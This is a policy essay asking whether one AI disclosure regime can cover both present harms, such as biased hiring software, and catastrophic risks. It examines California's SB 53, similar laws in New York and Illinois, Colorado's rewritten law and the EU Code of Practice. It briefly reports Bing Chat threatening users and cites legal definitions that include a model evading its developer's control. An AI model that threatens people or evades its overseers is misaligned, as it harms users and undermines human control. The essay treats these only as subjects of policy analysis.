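# Whether one AI disclosure regime can serve both present-harm and catastrophic-risk goals

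## The claim that one set of disclosure rules can serve two goals

AI disclosure rules require companies to report on the artificial intelligence they build or use. Depending on the law, a company may have to publish its safety test results, report an accident to a government office, or tell people that software helped make a decision about them. Lawmakers have written these rules with two goals. One is to hold companies accountable for present harms, which AI already causes in ordinary use, such as discrimination, privacy loss and consumer deception. The other is to get early warning of catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI model causes mass death or very large damage. New York City's law on hiring audits serves accountability. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, aims mainly at early warning.

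Some advocates hold that a single disclosure regime could address both present harms and catastrophic risks. A regime here means the reporting rules plus the bodies that receive and check the reports and enforce the rules. Two cases illustrate what it would have to manage.

Suppose an employer screens job applications with software that marks women down. A woman who gets a low score and is rejected without a human reading her application cannot detect the bias from that one rejection, because it shows only in the rates at which the software passes men and women. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a rough test for such rates, the 80% rule. If a protected group passes at less than 80% of the majority group's rate, that is prima facie evidence of discrimination. A tool that passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has a ratio of 60% and fails. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment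 Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rule is only guidance and does not capture all of discrimination law. To apply the test, someone has to calculate the rates, and then let the applicant, her lawyer or the city see the result.

Now take a government that hears of a new model and wants to know whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody has come to harm, and there is no rate to calculate. The facts that matter sit in the company's own test results, and officials need them before the release or very soon after. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article from a news site on AI policy, warned that a company could put such a model on the market without politicians or the public knowing. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published anything on safety testing, and in the meantime outsiders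 could not tell whether it had done any. OpenAI issued no system card at all for GPT-4.1. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests, limits and safeguards.)

### What a disclosure rule does

Disclosure is an old tool. Harvard's Ash Center lists American examples: the financial reporting that followed investors' losses in the Depression, safety ratings on new cars, and nutrition labels on soup. Disclosure rules leave a company free to sell its product. Licensing is stricter, since the company must meet set criteria before it may build or release the product. Liability makes the company pay after the product has hurt someone.

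Guha and colleagues, who compare the main proposals for regulating AI, use "disclosure" only for information that goes to the public and "registration" for information that goes to the government. Recent laws mix the two. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses public documents such as system cards alongside the private periodic reports that companies owe under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It makes sense to count both as disclosure duties, because one of the points in dispute is who should read what.

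Disclosure rules are appealing partly because they need less agreement than other rules. Guha and colleagues give the example of facial recognition in policing. Legislators can ban it only if most of them believe that its harms outweigh its benefits, but they can make police departments report their use of it if most believe that the public ought to know. People who rank the dangers of AI differently can therefore vote for the same reporting rule.

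That agreement is easy to reach partly because the rule does little by itself. According to Guha and colleagues, sceptics of disclosure argue that securities reporting works because shareholders have the money to sue over false statements and analysts turn long filings into prices that ordinary investors can read. A rejected job applicant has no analyst to interpret what a company discloses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes transparency as a necessary foundation for accountability, but one that is often insufficient unless someone can also verify what companies report.

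### Models, systems and their use on people

A model is the trained program, for example a large language model that can write, code and answer questions. A system is a product that adds an interface, instructions and often other data to a model, such as the screening software that the employer uses on applicants. A developer is a company that builds a model or a system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it on people. One hiring decision may therefore involve a model developer, a software vendor and an employer who have never dealt with each other directly.

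The applicant is none of these. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, an anonymous respondent complained that the usual lists of AI actors leave out people who are affected by a user's decision but do not use the AI themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI subject" for whoever bears the effects, which can be a person, a firm or society at large.

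Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same company, as with Google's Gemini chatbot. Companies also use new models internally, mainly to speed up AI research, and Charnock and colleagues want disclosure about that too. In such cases there is no outside deployer to report anything.

Guha and colleagues also distinguish three levels of disclosure, which cover an institution (this employer uses software in hiring), a system (it passes women at 60% of the men's rate) and a single prediction (why this applicant scored low). The applicant could use all three. Officials worried about weapons would learn almost nothing from a single prediction but a good deal from tests of the whole model.

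### The case for one regime

Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that one set of disclosure rules can serve both goals in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, published on the legal site Lawfare in August 2024. Zachary Arnold, an attorney, and Helen Toner both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their motive was partly political, because technology companies were lobbying against rules of either sort while people who feared human extinction and people who fought discrimination attacked each other.

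Arnold and Toner argued for disclosure because the companies that build and sell AI know far more about it than the policymakers trying to govern it. Disclosing training data, internal test results and accounts of how a company manages risk would narrow that gap. Governments could use the information to act on present harms and to get advance notice of worse ones, because present failures can reveal "failure modes" of later, more powerful systems, which many people expect to be scaled-up versions of today's. Arnold and Toner therefore proposed mandatory disclosure for high-stakes AI and a public incident-tracking system with government funding and investigative powers, like the one aviation already has.

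Supporters of a single regime are right that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want disclosure. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control, but finds that they support many of the same policies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) maps 3,550 papers from the two fields and finds a shared concern with transparency and weak governance.

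Still, most of the argument shows only that both goals need information, not that they need the same information. Only the point about failure modes supports the stronger claim, and how far it does so seems to depend on the harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a good example. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat occasionally threatened its users. Nobody got hurt, and Microsoft patched the product without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Such an account would have interested anyone who worries about stronger systems behaving the same way. Screening software that marks women down is less clearly a warning about catastrophic risk. Engineers may learn something from it about how models absorb unwanted patterns from data, but it is hard to see what officials would learn from it about weapons.

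Casper and colleagues also make the case more fully. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that uncertainty about AI's dangers can be a reason to delay substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since process rules produce the missing evidence. They then list 15 regulatory goals, which they call fully "risk-agnostic." Most are documentation duties, and they cover risk assessments, monitoring after release, security measures and incident reports. Authorities would get the full documents and the public a redacted copy. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, which would give every developer a reason to be careful before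 anything went wrong.

The list is neutral about risks, but nearly all its documentation duties fall on developers, mostly those of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. An employer that screens applicants with a modest tool from a small vendor would have to report nothing. The duty most relevant to a rejected applicant requires frontier developers to report periodically on how people use their systems and with what effects, which is what companies have been worst at disclosing. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored 15% on average for openness about the downstream impact of their models, compared with 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

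Burtell and Mahmood (2026) propose a similar scheme from the political right in *AI Transparency*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute. They want developers to publish the values and behaviour they train for, a safety plan, test results and serious incidents, and they expect one set of documents to help with political bias, child safety and national security. One of their cases is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit over his death, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, and the public learned of it only through the litigation. One set of documents could plausibly work in this case because one company trained the model, ran the chatbot and held the records. The brief does not discuss hiring or credit, where an organisation other than the developer makes the decision.

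### The case for separate rules

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) take no side on particular bills, but their main principle weighs against a single regime. They argue that a rule works better the more exactly lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They divide the industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and treat model developers and application deployers as separate targets.

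The two cases are far apart on that map. The employer chose the screening software and decided how much weight to give its score, and New York City accordingly puts the audit duty on employers. A dangerous skill in biology is in the model once the developer trains it, and only the developer can test for it before release. However, another comment in the expert survey was that specialist developers very often inherit the decisions and capabilities of the platform they build on, so some of the bias in a hiring tool could come from a model developer that doesn't know of the employer.

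The two goals also need different measurements. The 80% comparison needs real applicants whose sex or ethnicity someone has recorded, and the result can change from one employer to the next. The data is hard to get because privacy rules require organisations to collect as little as possible. Of 25 US federal agencies told to check their programmes for unequal treatment, 21 reported data problems, according to Guha and colleagues. Testing whether a model helps with weapons means comparing what a person can do with it and without it. In 2023, students with no scientific training got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, but Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Models have improved enormously since, so that result is out of date, but an official would still need to see how much the model adds to what people can do without it.

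The two disclosures also call for action by different people. The applicant needs help from a lawyer or an anti-discrimination agency, and she needs the figures to be public. The weapons result should go quickly to biosecurity officials, and parts of it perhaps to nobody else.

Allmendinger and colleagues provide some evidence that a disclosure rule written for one audience can leave out what others need to know. US companies must tell investors about risks that could affect the share price, including AI risks. The researchers matched incidents from public databases to these filings and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, half were of a type the company never mentioned. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security breaches, but 2% of what the researchers call social system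 harms, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Even if any mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure, 26% of the incidents would have gone unmentioned. Securities law is designed to inform investors about financial risks, so a regime designed for both goals need not repeat this pattern. It would, however, have to name harms to outsiders explicitly, because companies rarely disclose them otherwise.

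Guha and colleagues go further and object to any proposal that promises safety, fairness, privacy and accuracy all at once, because these goals conflict. I think this objection is stronger against rules that set standards than against disclosure rules. A company can publish both a bias figure and the results of a weapons test without trading one off against the other, and Guha and colleagues themselves recommend that developers report adverse events.

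### Three things "one regime" can mean

People use "one regime" for different things, and the answer may well differ for each.

One set of disclosure rules can mean that a company publishes a single report covering bias, privacy, weapons and whatever else the law lists. This suits a firm that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it. It does little for a job applicant rejected by an employer that uses another company's model, because the developer does not have the employer's hiring figures and may not know that the employer exists. The list of harms would also have to grow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes safety plans that deal with "a set of severe harms", which probably do not include unequal hiring rates.

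The claim can mean one law with separate duties. Model developers would report their tests for dangerous abilities, and employers would report selection rates, under the same statute and perhaps to the same office. This is compatible with Curl and Rozenshtein's principle, since each duty can fall on the actor best placed to carry it out. The difficulty is that legislators would have to settle who is responsible for what when a vendor builds on another company's model, which Guha and colleagues count among the unsolved problems of AI regulation, and win a majority for both sets of duties at once.

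One set of rules can also mean separate laws that share definitions, reporting channels and enforcers. A city could keep its hiring law and a state its frontier law if both defined "deployer" and "incident" the same way and used the same reporting channel. Bommasani and colleagues lean toward this approach for incidents, suggesting that existing regulators could handle many of the problems a reporting system uncovers without new AI-specific powers. Several US agencies already regulate AI in their own fields, including medical devices, credit and employment, and Guha and colleagues doubt that a new super-agency could absorb them.

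In Washington, the phrase often refers instead to a single national rule that would replace many state ones. AI companies have asked for such a rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), which reported on a bipartisan bill that would require the largest developers to publish information about how they train their models. A national rule could still serve only one of the two goals.

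Arnold and Toner did not choose among these versions. Their incident tracker would work under linked laws, while their disclosure duty for high-stakes AI seems closer to a single law. Linked laws are probably the easiest to pass, because a legislature can add them one at a time. But they make it hardest to use present failures as warnings of later ones, because someone would have to compare the employers' reports with the developers' reports, and a shared definition of "incident" does not assign anyone that job.

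## Who must report under California's law, and about which harms

SB 53's reach depends on how it defines "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk." The Legislature wrote both definitions with early warning in mind. Screening software that rates women lower falls outside both, so broadening only one would not make the law cover it.

### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier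 developer. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must disclose much more.

Counting operations suits early warning because a developer can estimate the number before training begins. Bommasani and colleagues compared this measure with the alternatives in the report Newsom requested. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it is trained, or measure its effect on the public until people use it, so a law that relied on those measures would apply to the developer late. They still considered computing power a poor predictor of risk, because it leaves out how companies distribute a model and what people do with it, and they would use it at most as a simple first filter. They also advised against general thresholds for company size, since a small firm like DeepSeek in China can build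 an influential and possibly risky model.

The Legislature used both measures anyway. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue threshold in a letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They argued that the law should apply according to a model's risk, not the firm's size. Their objection has merit even if early warning is the only goal, because a company with $400 million in revenue could train a model as capable as a larger rival's and escape most of the duties. Legislators seem to have known this, since they wrote in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

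The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition puts needless duties on fairly harmless models. California's law addresses this problem with a yearly review of its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, but only the Legislature can do so.

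### What the companies must publish

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has seven required items:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
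- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these is a test result, so an official could not learn from the $400 million company's report whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The company would still have to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

Two of the seven items are nearly relevant to the rejected job applicant's case. If a developer's terms forbid customers from using its model to make hiring decisions without human review, that is a general restriction on use and belongs in the report. Her lawyer might find it useful to know that the employer's vendor had broken those terms, but the report would not show whether any vendor had.

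A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. The framework is a separate document that large developers must publish and follow, and must review every year. It describes, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how it manages the risk from using its models internally. Developers set their own thresholds. As the committee explained, the bill prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

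A company can put all of this into its system card, and most large developers were already publishing one. The company may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

System cards often cover bias, but SB 53 does not require this, because its four required summaries concern only catastrophic risk. A company that has tested how its model ranks identical CVs with male and female names may publish the result or keep it private. The law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework, so a false statement about bias in a system card would not break SB 53, although it might break consumer protection law.

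### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The ordinary phrase could cover a good deal, but SB 53's own definition is narrow. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a harm above a certain size. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer "serious injury", or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

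- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

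The list of conduct excludes discrimination. Rejecting women more often than men can violate civil rights law, but it is not a cyberattack or one of the four crimes, it gives no one a weapon, and the software has not escaped anyone's control. The other conditions are also obstacles, because hiring discrimination usually builds up over thousands of separate decisions, and a recruiter who looks at the scores may well count as meaningful human oversight.

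"Serious injury" is less clear because the Legislature did not define it. The rules on urgent incidents say "serious physical injury," so a lawyer could argue that the shorter phrase includes harm to someone's livelihood. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not help the applicant, because the list of conduct would still apply.

Some other present harms come closer to qualifying. Theft under SB 53 includes theft by false pretence, so a fraud could qualify. If a frontier model ran a scam without human supervision and took more than $1 billion in one incident, the event would be both consumer deception and a catastrophe under SB 53. Most AI fraud doesn't meet these conditions. When a criminal clones a voice to trick one family, a human is in charge and the sum is far too small. Adam Raine's death after his conversations with ChatGPT doesn't qualify either, because there were too few victims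 and the conduct isn't on the law's list.

### An invented hiring tool

Suppose a small vendor sells software that scores job applications by sending each one to another company's frontier model and turning the answer into a number. Because of a flaw, the software wrongly rejects 120,000 qualified people at several hundred employers over 18 months, and each of them loses $10,000 in pay before finding other work. The total loss is $1.2 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold.

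The 120,000 rejections are still not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. They came from hundreds of employers, so it is hard to call them a single incident, though the applicants' lawyers could answer that one faulty update caused them all, and a court might agree. SB 53 counts intangible property, but wages from a job that someone never got are arguably not something the person owned and lost. A court might disagree there too. If the vendor's own scoring code introduced the flaw, the exception for other software could also apply.

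Even if the applicants won every one of those arguments, they would still have to show that the model helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed acts without oversight, or evaded control. It did none of these, so the result would be the same even if 12 million people were rejected and losses reached $120 billion.

Under SB 53, a vendor that only sends text to someone else's model is plainly not a frontier developer, because it has trained nothing. The law is harder to apply when a vendor adapts a model, as vendors often do. Suppose the original developer used 2 × 10^26 operations and the vendor fine-tunes the model on old hiring records with another 10^22. The count for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later modification, so the adapted model may well be a frontier model itself. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough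 computing power to meet the threshold, and the vendor used only about one part in 20,000 of the total, so the most natural reading excludes the vendor.

In their letter to the committee, the trade groups complained that the bill did not address companies that modify other companies' models. They asked for a sentence ending the original developer's duties once an unaffiliated firm had substantially changed the model, but the signed law does not include one.

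Covering the vendor would achieve little, because it would have to report only the seven basic items, none of which is a selection rate, and the employers would have to report nothing. If a large frontier developer sold the hiring tool itself, SB 53 would cover it fully. But even if it had the applicants' data, it would have no duty to report that its tool rejects women unfairly, because unfair rejection is not one of the harms in the definition. To make the law reach hiring, a legislature would have to change both who reports and which harms they report.

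### What the Legislature left out

The Legislature's findings cite the California Report on Frontier AI Policy as the source of sound principles for AI policy. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues named five areas in which developers disclose too little. SB 53 addresses three of them, each only in part.

| Area | What Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to learn | What SB 53 requires |
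|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | How developers get training data, for example by crawling the web, buying licences or paying workers | Nothing; a separate California law covers training data |
| Safety practices | Which risks a model carries, what the developer does about them, and how it justifies its decisions | A published framework, from large developers, on catastrophic risk |
| Security practices | How well developers protect unreleased model weights from theft | A description in the same framework |
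| Testing before release | Results of the developer's and outsiders' tests, with the time and access outsiders had | Summaries, from large developers, on catastrophic risk |
| Downstream impact | How people use models across the economy and where the models cause harm | Nothing |

The missing last row matters most for present harms. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that companies that host models for download, or run them for paying customers, could report on use instead of developers by regularly publishing figures on who is adopting the models. The applicant could not learn from these figures how the employer's tool treats women, but officials could see when many employers depend on the same model, and so where to look for bias.

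In the report, Bommasani and colleagues took Newsom's request to be mainly about frontier models. They listed downstream applications among the topics outside their scope, although many commenters on the draft had raised them. The report therefore had no chapter on hiring for the Legislature to leave out.

Lobbying did not push discrimination out of the bill either. The committee's July analysis describes an earlier text with a looser definition of catastrophic risk. The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the $1 billion could consist of damage to "rights in money or property". Under that text the applicants would have had a much better case on the first two obstacles, since a tool that rejects people for 18 months looks like a course of conduct, and lost pay might count as damage to rights in money. But the July bill also required a "dangerous capability",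 and its list of those capabilities, which was close to the present list of conduct, did not include unfair hiring.

Most of what the Legislature cut between July and September was protection against catastrophic risk. According to the committee's September analysis, the changes were meant to answer opponents' objections. The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk covered a model that could assist in a cyberattack. The signed law covers only a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to leave out a model that helps human hackers do $1 billion of damage. Large developers would have had to publish the results of their risk assessments, say how much access outside testers had, and explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but they now publish summaries. Their assessments of internal use would also have been public,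 but they now send summaries of these to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The Legislature also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

One change went the other way. The threshold for deaths and serious injuries fell from 100 people to 50.

### Why the focus, and what critics answer

The legislative argument for a short list of harms rests on what Bommasani and colleagues call marginal risk. They advised policymakers to ask whether foundation models create risks beyond those already known from earlier technology, such as search engines. The committee applied this test to the bill and concluded that each kind of conduct on the list used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might point someone to articles about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could pull the information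 together and guide the person through making one. Hiring discrimination is a weak case under this test because employers have discriminated without any software.

The Legislature's findings also call for a law that alerts the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." A rule on hiring tools would burden such companies, since a vendor does not need a frontier model to screen applications.

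The marginal risk test is a sensible reason to deal with weapons first, but a weaker reason to leave bias out. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific report, sorted the risks of AI by strength of evidence. They put bias and privacy violations among the harms with clear and established evidence, and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those with unclear but growing evidence. SB 53 covers the second group and none of the first, apart from rare cases of fraud that are large and autonomous enough to qualify.

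Bias in software can also create a new kind of risk, because a flaw in one model can affect the applicants of every company whose vendor uses it, as in the invented example, while a prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants of only one company. According to the committee's own analysis, when critical sectors such as health care and finance rely on a few frontier models, a bias in one of them can cause failures throughout the sector. By the committee's test, that is a marginal risk.

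Governor Newsom had made a similar objection to an earlier bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it took no account of whether a system was involved in critical decision-making or used sensitive data. A year later he signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, which takes no account of those factors either. Signing it did not contradict the veto, because he had other reasons for rejecting SB 1047 and SB 53 is a much lighter law.

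Howell (2026) gives a different answer in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Howell argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot do that job alone and should not have to. On this view, laws like SB 53 leave a gap, but adding items to the developers' reports is not the way to fill it. That seems right in the hiring example, since the employers hold the figures.

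The strongest defence of the Legislature is that SB 53 leaves room for other laws. Its duties add to existing ones. It overrides local rules only if a city or county adopted them after the start of 2025 and they deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not stop a California city from passing a hiring audit law like New York City's.

That may help explain who supported the bill. The committee listed the state's labour federation, Oakland Privacy and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media as supporters, alongside the Existential Risk Observatory and the Center for AI Policy. Arnold and Toner hoped disclosure would bring this coalition together, but the bill it backed addresses the concerns of only some of its members. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the last amendments.

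### New York and Illinois copied the definition

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 matters well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have already enacted versions of the law. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes them all as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

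The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

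Illinois's audits do not help the rejected applicant. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, which addresses catastrophic risk. Illinois defines that risk much as California does, as mass casualties or property damage that a model contributes to by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control. The law gives developers no reason to address bias in their frameworks, and if a framework omits it, the auditor has nothing about bias to check.

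The Illinois law's first disclosure duties and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements follow on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Other states may join them. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

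This helps early warning, since one report can satisfy several states and nobody has to reconcile conflicting definitions. It also means that California's choice of which harms to cover is becoming the usual one. That fits a pattern Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe in *The new frontier*, where they note that state AI bills in 2025 typically dealt with one or two kinds of harm and did not attempt anything as comprehensive as the EU's AI Act.

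### Colorado's law starts from the decision

Unlike California's law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied to "high-risk" systems that were a "substantial factor" in what it called consequential decisions, regardless of how much computing power went into the model. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists these as decisions on financial services, medical care, housing, jobs and some other services. The act would have covered the hypothetical hiring tool whether it ran on a frontier model or on something far simpler.

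The Act would also have required both vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It called for annual impact assessments, which would have examined how the tools affected applicants.

None of this took effect. The legislature first moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. It then replaced the whole Act with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, two weeks after its introduction.

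The replacement covers "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to "materially influence" consequential decisions. It still focuses on use but requires much less. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the duty of care and the annual impact assessments are gone too. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the remaining requirements are transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

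As of early December 2026, companies have no obligations under either Colorado law, because the old Act is repealed and the new one applies only to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The attorney general has until that date to adopt rules specifying the disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

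If the law does start on time, a rejected applicant in Colorado will be better off than one who can rely only on SB 53. She should find out that software materially influenced the decision, and a person may have to review it. She probably won't get the comparison between men and women, because a company can notify every applicant and keep every record without calculating the rates at which its tool passes each group. New York City's audits are meant to produce those rates. The impact assessments under the 2024 Act were more likely to produce something similar.

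Colorado's trigger also does not serve officials who worry about weapons. A model that can help an untrained person make a pathogen does not make decisions about jobs, homes or loans, so its developer would have nothing to report about that danger. A law about decisions also comes too late for these officials, because it applies only once a company uses a system on people, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. SB 53 can reach a developer during training, before anyone knows which vendors will build on the model or which employers will buy from them. A regime for both goals would need both triggers, and the duties under each would usually fall on different companies at different times.

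## How discrimination became optional in Europe's code for general-purpose models

California's Legislature never put discrimination among the risks that frontier developers must report on, but in late 2024 two drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI told developers to assess large-scale discrimination alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The drafters dropped discrimination from the mandatory list in March 2025, and the final text of July 2025 restored only part of what they had removed. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a single risk list for both present harms and catastrophic risks.

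### The Code and the people who wrote it

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to test these models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, and the European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write it. Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the list of systemic risks. The chapter's chairs were Matthias Samwald; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risk.

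The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed wide consultation. Its opening statement lists 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

No company has to sign the Code. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, compare it to an instruction manual and say that developers who follow it get a "presumption of compliance" with the Act. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states only that following the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance, not conclusive evidence of it. But a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the AI Office that it complies by some other route, so the Code's risk list still has considerable force.

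### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

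This definition is much broader than the one for catastrophic risk in SB 53. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and it names fundamental rights, which in EU law include the right to non-discrimination. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further and mentions that models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination" to individuals, communities or societies. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot override an article.

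The Act has a separate test for which models count. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and one criterion is how many people and businesses use it.

### Four versions of the list

| Text | Risks that every signatory must assess | Where discrimination stood |
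|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the mandatory list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the mandatory list, with a narrower description |
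| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | An example of "other" risks for potential consideration |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example that signatories draw on when they look for further risks |

The November draft defined the risk in one line, as large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, thought this too narrow. CDT (2024) argued that "large-scale" could make discrimination against small minorities a lower priority, although protecting minorities is the core purpose of the right to non-discrimination. It also objected to "illegal", because nobody yet knew exactly how anti-discrimination law applied to these models.

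The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, limited its discrimination category to discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies and left out deliberate misuse. Its two examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the use of a model to build further applications, which could carry illegal discriminatory patterns into many products at once.

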